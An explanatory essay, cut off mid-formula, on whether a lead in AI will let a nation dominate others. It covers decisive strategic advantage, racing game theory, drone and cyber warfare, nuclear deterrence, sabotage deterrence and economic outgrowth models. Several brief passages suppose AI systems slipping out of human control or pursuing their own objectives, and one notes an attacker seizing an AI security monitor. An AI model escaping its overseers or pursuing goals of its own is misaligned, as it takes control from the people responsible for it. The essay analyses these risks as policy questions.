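# Whether AI will decide the political fate of nations, and how technology relates to the common good

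## The claim that AI will decide which nations and rulers prevail

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as writing, planning, proving theorems or recognising a face. Over the past decade, presidents, strategists and heads of AI companies have said that whoever leads in AI will dominate other countries. Some add that it could make a ruler impossible to remove. The claim already has practical effects. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued against limits on its use of copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in a race with China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

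### The basic terms

The AI systems at issue are mostly large neural networks, called models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text, images and computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training and running it takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run it. The developer cannot then withdraw it. At the end of 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.

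Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the mental work that humans can do, but definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field, whereas Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the term for systems that can automate most human tasks. Two people can therefore agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Where the exact threshold does not matter, "advanced AI" here means AI that handles most demanding mental work at or above the level of skilled people.

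An American official who talks of leading in "super intelligence" may now mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). A week later he signed an executive order to replace the older term, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

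Current models can carry out long tasks by themselves. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. This falls short of AGI as defined above, but their role in research matters because the strongest versions of the claim about nations assume that AI will speed up its own improvement.

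### How the claim took shape

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for this claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that humans dominate other animals because they have cleverer brains, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains, humanity's fate might depend on the machines in the same way. The first project to build such machines might gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

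A decisive strategic advantage requires far more than winning a war or having the largest economy. It also depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the discussion site EA Forum, notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Early readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* saw that a great deal depends on how fast AI capabilities grow. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of his chapter on decisive strategic advantage. There, the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget, made a thousand times more productive, would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world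 by surprise, but without such a jump he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

Three years later a similar slogan reached world politics. On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin gave a "science lesson" to open the Russian school year and told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). Putin spoke of threats as well as opportunities and warned against anyone gaining a monopoly, according to the Associated Press story *the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017), so it would be a mistake to read his remark as a Russian plan of conquest. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side whose drones had been destroyed would have to surrender. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and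 the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, credits him with moving AI from the laboratories to the front of international politics.

For some years afterwards, "AI race" could mean a contest for world domination or just commercial rivalry, and it was often hard to tell which. Mateusz writes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that this changed in 2024, largely because of two essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI and share its benefits with countries that backed the coalition. The other essay was the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The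 New Atlantis, so he had a financial stake in being believed.

Aschenbrenner made the claim most fully in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argued that superintelligence would act as billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be decisive, and if AI improved itself quickly enough, a lead of months might be enough. A dictator with such machines could run a police force that never disobeys, which would end the risk of coups and revolts. Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because each side would fear that falling months behind meant falling behind permanently.

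*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's later review of his forecasts, rates his dated narratives as more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The claim that AI will decide which nations prevail depends on both kinds of forecast coming true.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, respectively an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and an AI entrepreneur, accept that AI could give a state dominance over its rivals, but doubt that anyone could pursue it unhindered. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in many ways while nuclear deterrence, the threat of devastating retaliation, stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. Only the monopoly amounts to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage,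 and they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving it.

They compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs to show how large such a gap would be. Bostrom's readers had already argued over that example in 2014. Some thought it proved that a few hundred men with better technology could topple an empire, and others replied that the Spaniards were also helped by imported disease and large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, answered that an AGI trying to take over would find local allies too. He has a point, but the example then supports a vaguer claim than victory by technology alone.

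The US government has also come to describe AI development as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In September 2026 Trump said that the winner would gain a decisive global advantage, as Goli Innocent reported in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026).

Official Chinese statements have been different. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting a few countries and companies keep the technology to themselves. A country that trails in AI has good reason to say this, so the speech is weak evidence of what China would do if it led. In early 2025, Mateusz found much Chinese talk of leading in AI and using it to expand economic, political and military power, but no clear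 statement for or against using it to seek world domination.

### Four claims in one

Aschenbrenner's chapter contains at least four claims, and public debate seldom keeps them apart:

1. AI will matter greatly for how much power countries have relative to one another (the importance claim).
2. The country or company that leads in AI will gain lasting dominance (the dominance claim).
3. AI favours one kind of regime, usually dictatorship, over others (the regime claim).
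4. Nobody can choose otherwise: every state must race or lose (the no-choice claim).

Mateusz similarly divides the narrower argument that the United States should race to build AI. He separates the claim that AI could grant dominance at all from the claims that the United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the investment, that American dominance would be good, and that racing remains the best bet once rivals react. He says people usually debate only the claim about racing and assume the others.

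AI could matter enormously even if everything else on the list is false. If all the large countries adopted it at about the same pace, democracies got as much out of it as dictatorships, and governments agreed on limits, a country that used AI badly would still lose ground. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) make roughly this claim, and no stronger one, in *AI and Geopolitics*, written for the research institute RAND. They write that nations could gain or lose power depending on how they harness and manage AI.

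The dominance claim implies the importance claim, since nobody can dominate the world through AI that hardly affects power. It does not depend on the regime claim or the no-choice claim, because a democracy might win simply by developing the AI first, in a race that a treaty could have prevented.

The regime claim is about power inside countries. If every government could buy the same AI tools for watching and policing its citizens, dictators everywhere would become harder to overthrow, even though no country would gain on any other and each government would be free not to buy the tools.

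The no-choice claim could hold even if AI gave no state an advantage over the others. States that fear one another may all spend heavily on AI and end up with the same relative power as before. Mateusz describes a worse version, in which neither the United States nor China gains a decisive advantage and the two end up in something like the Cold War standoff, with a high risk of a destructive exchange.

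However, much of the support for the no-choice claim does come from the dominance claim, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show with a simple game in which two countries each decide whether to race to AGI. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

| What happens | Payoff to a country, as advocates of racing see it | Payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision |
|---|---|---|
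| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the advocates' version, a country gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it illustrates the claim that countries have no choice but to race. The revised version lowers the payoff for racing alone because a decisive strategic advantage may never come. It also lowers the payoff when both race because haste raises the risk of catastrophe. A country whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing, so mutual restraint can last.

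Restraint is still unsafe under the revised payoffs. If a rival races, racing yields a higher payoff than holding back (1 rather than 0), and it never yields a lower one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to start. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about what governments will believe about each other, which cannot be derived from a payoff table.

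### What would count as evidence

The useful comparison for the importance claim is between countries, armies or industries that use a lot of AI and similar ones that use little. Test scores are poor evidence here because they measure what a model can do, and a country can have an excellent model but do little with it.

The dominance claim depends on how large the leader's lead is, whether it grows, and how large a lead dominance requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The claim is weaker if followers keep catching up by copying or theft, and stronger if the gap widens as AI takes over AI research. The leader must also stay in control of its own systems. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever first builds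 superintelligence will rule. They contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect much the same technical progress but think humans will lose control of the result, in which case AI would decide the fate of nations but no nation would prevail.

Evidence on the claim about regimes would come from comparing dictatorships with and without AI to see whether those with it last longer or need fewer people's cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy?* (2026), a column in Asharq Al-Awsat, argues for the claim on the grounds that democracy responds to the distribution of material power, so it will change if AI changes that distribution. History can test whether political systems generally change with the distribution of power, but whether AI will shift power in only one direction is a separate question.

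Two kinds of evidence bear on the no-choice claim: how governments behave when a rival holds back, and whether past agreements to limit a technology have lasted. In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could argue that no AGI race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, talent still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight, but such evidence goes out of date quickly. A year later six forecasters, including Kokotajlo, published a plan to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, as Axios reported in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The plan assumes that governments have a choice, which only their actions can confirm or refute.

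### Tool or force, and for whose good

The no-choice claim raises an older question about technology in general. AI can be seen as a tool that does more or less what governments and companies want, or as a force that changes them whatever they want. The strong form of the second view, called technological determinism, holds that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines what kind of society results. AI adds a complication that steam engines did not. Pavel and colleagues warn that it could become "an actor, not just a factor" in world politics, with objectives that differ from those of any government or company.

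Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish whether racing serves a nation's own interest from whether its victory would be better for the world. Interests can also diverge within a country, where a state may grow stronger while most of its citizens become poorer or less free. Such a state would fail the standard usually called the common good, meaning the conditions and interests that members of a community share and that their institutions are meant to serve.

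## How a lead in AI could become a lead in war

Military force is the most direct way to turn a lead in AI into power over other countries. A better model could help a country invent weapons, break into enemy computers, plan operations or run large numbers of cheap machines. But the country must also build what the model designs, make sure it works, train people to use it and keep it secret long enough to benefit from it, all before its rivals respond.

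### From a design to a working weapon

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers a model that works out how to make drone swarms far more effective. Factories would still have to produce the drones, and an army would then have to fit them into its operations. Each stage would take thousands of decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. Fearon thinks greater intelligence cannot remove this obstacle, and he cites theorems showing that no procedure for combining people's preferences can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. The theorems rule out a perfect procedure, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion, because a government that simply gave orders to automated factories might still build weapons very fast.

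The United States has the strongest AI models, but it has trouble mass-producing small drones, which are already common on the battlefield. The US Army wants at least a million drones by 2028, and American industry cannot yet build small drones on anything like that scale.

This bottleneck may ease. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. A leading country could then build new forces faster than its rivals could build defences against them. Fearon agrees that the largest military gains may go to the country that makes its arms industry far more efficient, but he expects that efficiency to depend more on society and government than on AI.

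AI could make a difference sooner in cyberattacks, because they don't require factories. The attacker still has to get in unnoticed and have forces ready to exploit the damage before the defender repairs it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving the leading cyber powers, few cyberattacks have had much effect. Human hackers carried out those attacks, though, and a large lead in AI could change the results. Fearon accepts that a side able to find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications would gain a great deal, at least for a while.

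### RAND's four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, written for RAND, Burdette and six colleagues (2026) divide war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

The case for quantity rests on a model of attrition that dates from the First World War. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a detailed account of the RAND study, describes 300 superb jets fighting 950 cheap drones, with each jet nine times as lethal as a drone. Under the model, called Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

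- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. A larger force has two advantages, because it does more damage and the enemy has to divide its fire among more targets.

The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If the drones and jets met in separate duels, numbers would count only once and the jets would win by 2,700 to 950. The swarm therefore needs enough coordination to bring most of its drones into the fight together, which is one of the things AI would have to supply.

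The ninefold figure comes from the Second World War, when the German Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The RAND team treats it as about the largest advantage in quality one advanced country can gain over another. People who expect superintelligence will reject that limit because it is based on weapons designed by humans, but they would still have to account for cost. China's crewed J-20 jet costs roughly 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter like the American XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental drone, so 950 of the robots would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

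The RAND team thinks AI could make the battlefield more confusing, because although it can help find hidden tanks and launchers, it can also manage decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Approximate methods often do well on ordinary cases, so this difficulty protects the hiding side only if it can keep producing hard ones, for example with cheap decoys.

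The team expects armies to keep their present compromise on command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. Headquarters and frontline units will each know things the other does not, however good their software is. In cyber conflict, AI may come to favour defenders, because it can help programmers write code with fewer flaws for attackers to find. But the AI itself becomes a target, and an attacker who took over a network's AI security monitor could get into everything on that network.

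All this supports the importance claim better than the dominance claim. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team concludes that the advantage might go to the side that manages the transition best, even if its rival has better algorithms. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology.

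### What Ukraine has shown

The war in Ukraine has been the hardest test of cheap drones so far. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that drones have transformed warfare by making precise weapons available in large numbers. RAND researchers who studied the war are more cautious. They found that artillery supplied most of the massed firepower, and they say drones could be a cheap complement to it in long wars.

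In the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine, drones gave neither army a decisive edge. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, attributed this partly to the use of many commercial parts, which let each side quickly copy what the other had invented. Humans piloted most of the drones at that time. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves over the last several hundred metres to a target if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, but they are still far from planning their own attacks.

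Neither side has had a large lead in AI, so we can't learn from the war what such a lead would do. The war is better evidence of how long an advantage lasts once the enemy sees the weapon every day. Fearon also thinks the effect of drones suggests that better targeting will favour defenders, because an army has to cross ground to take territory, which exposes it.

### Why nuclear weapons raise the bar

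Even overwhelming superiority on the battlefield might not let one nuclear power conquer another. Nuclear deterrence works by convincing an enemy that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. A state therefore needs a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. States protect these forces by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks and keeping bombers ready to take off. When both sides have this capability, each can destroy the other no matter who fires first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction.

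North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet Fearon judges it quite secure against invasion. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

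A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power therefore requires a way around its deterrent. Aschenbrenner wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. A lead in AI might overcome a nuclear deterrent in three main ways.

The first is to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines. But an attacker would have to destroy almost all of them at about the same time. If it had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it would destroy all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers point out that if just 5 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal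 survived, it could still do the United States vast damage.

No one can rehearse such an attack on the real target either. Fearon thinks this matters more than the quality of the sensors, because thousands of untested steps would have to go right and even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. Meanwhile, the defender can add decoys or move its submarines. He repeats a suggestion that if AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

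A second possibility is a missile defence so good that retaliation fails. The defender would have to stop nearly every warhead, including those on hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. A rival could also avoid using missiles. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. In the extreme case, a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. As Fearon notes, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack Russian airfields.

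The third possibility is to disable the command systems so that the order to retaliate never arrives. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this more plausible than finding every weapon. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, but Rodriguez, who interviewed the pair, notes that the networks linking leaders to weapons are not protected this way. States can disconnect more of these systems from outside networks, and some have arranged to retaliate even if they lose central command. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

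These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon disarm a major nuclear power, but they depend on states adapting their defences in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states usually take a very long time to modify their strategic defences, so a rival's AI might find new weaknesses faster than engineers could fix the old ones. It also says that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race. Fearon's countermeasures exist mostly in principle, and some would take years to put in place.

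A more sweeping objection is that humans cannot know what a superintelligence could do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that people who ask whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies to this kind of argument that policy becomes hard to discuss usefully if we may imagine any power at all. The only rational course would then be to try to destroy all work on superintelligence everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. This is a fair point about policy, but it does not make the danger less likely.

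Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence protects them only if they have a nuclear ally. Fearon himself expects AI to help states take territory from non-nuclear opponents. AI might therefore decide the fate of many smaller nations even if the great powers remained unable to conquer one another.

### How large a lead would be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that dominance takes a lead of many capability levels, and they give several reasons why such a lead is hard to gain. Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, while followers can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the security of AI companies in 2025 at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop top-priority operations by the best-equipped states.

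If AI rapidly improved AI in a feedback loop, the leader might get far ahead before anyone could copy or steal the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that moving so fast would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. This is a good argument against racing, but it is less reassuring for the leader's rivals, who could be conquered either by the leader or by an AI it no longer controls.

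### The danger of attacking first

The belief that AI will give one country lasting dominance may be dangerous even if such dominance is unlikely, because a government that expects to lose permanently has a reason to act while it can. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries who see American AI as a threat to their survival may attack to stop it, even if a decisive strategic advantage turns out to be technically impossible.

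Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop the programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

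It would also be hard to know how far ahead a rival was. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still doubted the news. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect a breakthrough in AI. A government could therefore attack a rival that was nowhere near dominance, or fail to notice one that was close to it.

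War could also start without anyone choosing it. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes a "flash war," in which one side's automated systems react to what looks like an attack, the other side's react to that, and the fighting escalates before leaders understand what is happening. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

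Horowitz (2026) thinks this danger depends on how safe states believe their nuclear forces are. A state that trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait and let humans decide, whereas one that expects to lose its weapons in the first minutes of an attack has a reason to automate its response. If he is right, talk of AI that can disarm a nuclear power could make war more likely well before any such AI exists. Diplomacy also offers less reassurance than it did, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* has since called for talks between Trump and Xi Jinping on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

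### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using states' fear of a rival's AI to promote stability, through a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them. A state that expected this response would have little reason to make such a bid.

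The threat works only if each side can detect a dangerous project in time, can damage it badly enough, and believes that its rivals would really attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these conditions may become harder to meet. AI could help data centre operators fix software flaws and spot saboteurs. If covert methods stopped working, states would be left threatening each other with missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system inside.

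Sabotage also does little to stop algorithms and chips from improving. As they improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, which are the easiest targets, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to slow AI development for a while rather than stop it. They still think MAIM may be worth considering in an emergency, because the extra time could be used to make AI safer. They cannot say whether MAIM or an all-out race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

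*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay responding to the proposal, rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The two positions differ mainly over how dangerous a rival's lead would be. If a lead of a few months could end a nuclear state's independence, that state might reasonably refuse to rely on assurances. But if Fearon is right about second strikes, the state could probably survive a rival's lead, and bombing a data centre to prevent it would risk a nuclear war.

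### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper published in April, proposes that the United States prepare for advanced AI no matter who builds it first. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when each superpower became safer once it had forces that could ride out a surprise attack, because it no longer had to fire first for fear of losing them. Under the strategy, the United States would make its data centres, companies and other AI resources harder to knock out, and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces as they change.

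The strategy doesn't require winning the AI race or slowing it down. Frelinger and Mueller hope it would discourage attacks and leave future leaders with more options. It makes most sense if a rival's lead is dangerous but survivable. If superintelligence could defeat every defence within months, the strategy would fail, though racing or sabotage might fail too.

A leading country could also try to convince its rivals that it would never use AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest think this would be hard because a promise that binds a country today may not bind it once AI has made it far more powerful, and because its leaders or their intentions may change. But a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack, since a rival may be unsure that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would be used for conquest.

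RAND has tested how people might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support.

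In discussions of an invented crisis, participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Six discussions of a hypothetical case cannot predict what a real government would do.

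## How a lead in AI could become lasting economic dominance

A country might dominate the others without attacking them, by growing until it produced nearly all of the world's output. AI would have to keep its economy growing faster than its rivals' for a long time, rather than only make it richer.

### Growth that speeds up

Economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history, meaning output has risen by about the same percentage each year. Economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at 2 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a hundred years.

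Under faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises as the economy gets bigger, so the larger of two economies also grows faster. The researcher Tom Davidson illustrates this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the effect. At every moment the growth rate equals k times current output. Suppose that k is 0.01, that t counts years, and that two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. They begin by growing at 2 and 1 per cent a year, and then the gap opens:

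| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | about 51 |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it is only a toy model. Real growth would run into limits on energy, materials or things left to invent. But the two countries differ only in their starting size, and that is enough to make the gap between them grow.

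AI might produce this kind of growth by removing the limit that human labour places on an economy. At present, a country that keeps adding machines gains less from each one because it has only so many people to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work, the country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that this could bring back increasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled out explosive growth.

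Research could supply a second feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adapts a standard growth model in which new ideas get harder to find. In the model, A is the efficiency of AI, a is how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and b is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the rate at which A improves is proportional to A raised to the power 1 − b. This power is less than 1, so percentage growth slows over time. If AI does the research on a fixed amount of compute, the power becomes 1 + a − b, and growth is faster than exponential when a is larger than b. The model includes only efficiency gains, so AI that also became more intelligent might improve faster still.

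### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson's basic argument is that after AGI the largest economy would keep pulling ahead until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output. He then raises four objections.

Davidson argues that countries that trade with one another grow as a unit, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc with 75 per cent and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than 50 per cent to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50 per cent through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (He must mean a rise relative to everyone else's output,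 because eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent.) Britain started from a far smaller share, so this is a loose precedent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than 50 per cent.

Davidson next considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for example, depend on firms in several countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. He imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could threaten to end trade to get better terms, or separate its economy from the others gradually.

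Davidson finds only the third objection, copying, fairly convincing. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can take apart its products or learn from what it publishes. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. A superintelligent American system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

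Finally, outgrowing the world might set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies might make that effort against authoritarian countries, or a small group might do so after seizing power in a coup. He also suggests that the leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

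Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who argued over the conquistadors in 2014, replied in an online discussion of the essay that Davidson overrates copying, because people leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If AI made the leader's economy advance 100 times faster than normal, a rival's engineers would still need months to reproduce a new machine, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the followers would have powerful AI too, which would speed up copying as well as invention. They disagreed mainly about how far behind the followers' AI would be, and for how long. Davidson granted that a six-month lag could make copying too slow while AI software was improving very rapidly. But he expected that improvement to level off and the followers' AI to catch up, possibly with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo thought the leader would already have more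 than half of the useful economy by then. That depends on how quickly robots and factories could multiply, and neither was confident about it.

Even a huge economic lead might not bring political control over a country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy pointed this out to Davidson, who accepted that he had overlooked it.

### A lead that feeds on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a mathematical model built for RAND to address how strong copying would have to be to close a gap, which Davidson does not work out. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful amount of time. Such a lead gives the leader the resources for dominance, but he makes no claim about whether the leader could or would use them to coerce anyone.

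The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their technology (T), how widely they deploy AI (D), and how much hardware they have to run it on (H). The gaps are differences in logarithms, so a gap of zero means equality and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Together they produce an income gap, G. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

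- **Technology:** λ₁T + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)
- **Deployment:** ρT + λ₂D − τ × (D − H), where the last term applies only if D is larger than H
- **Hardware:** μG + λ₃H

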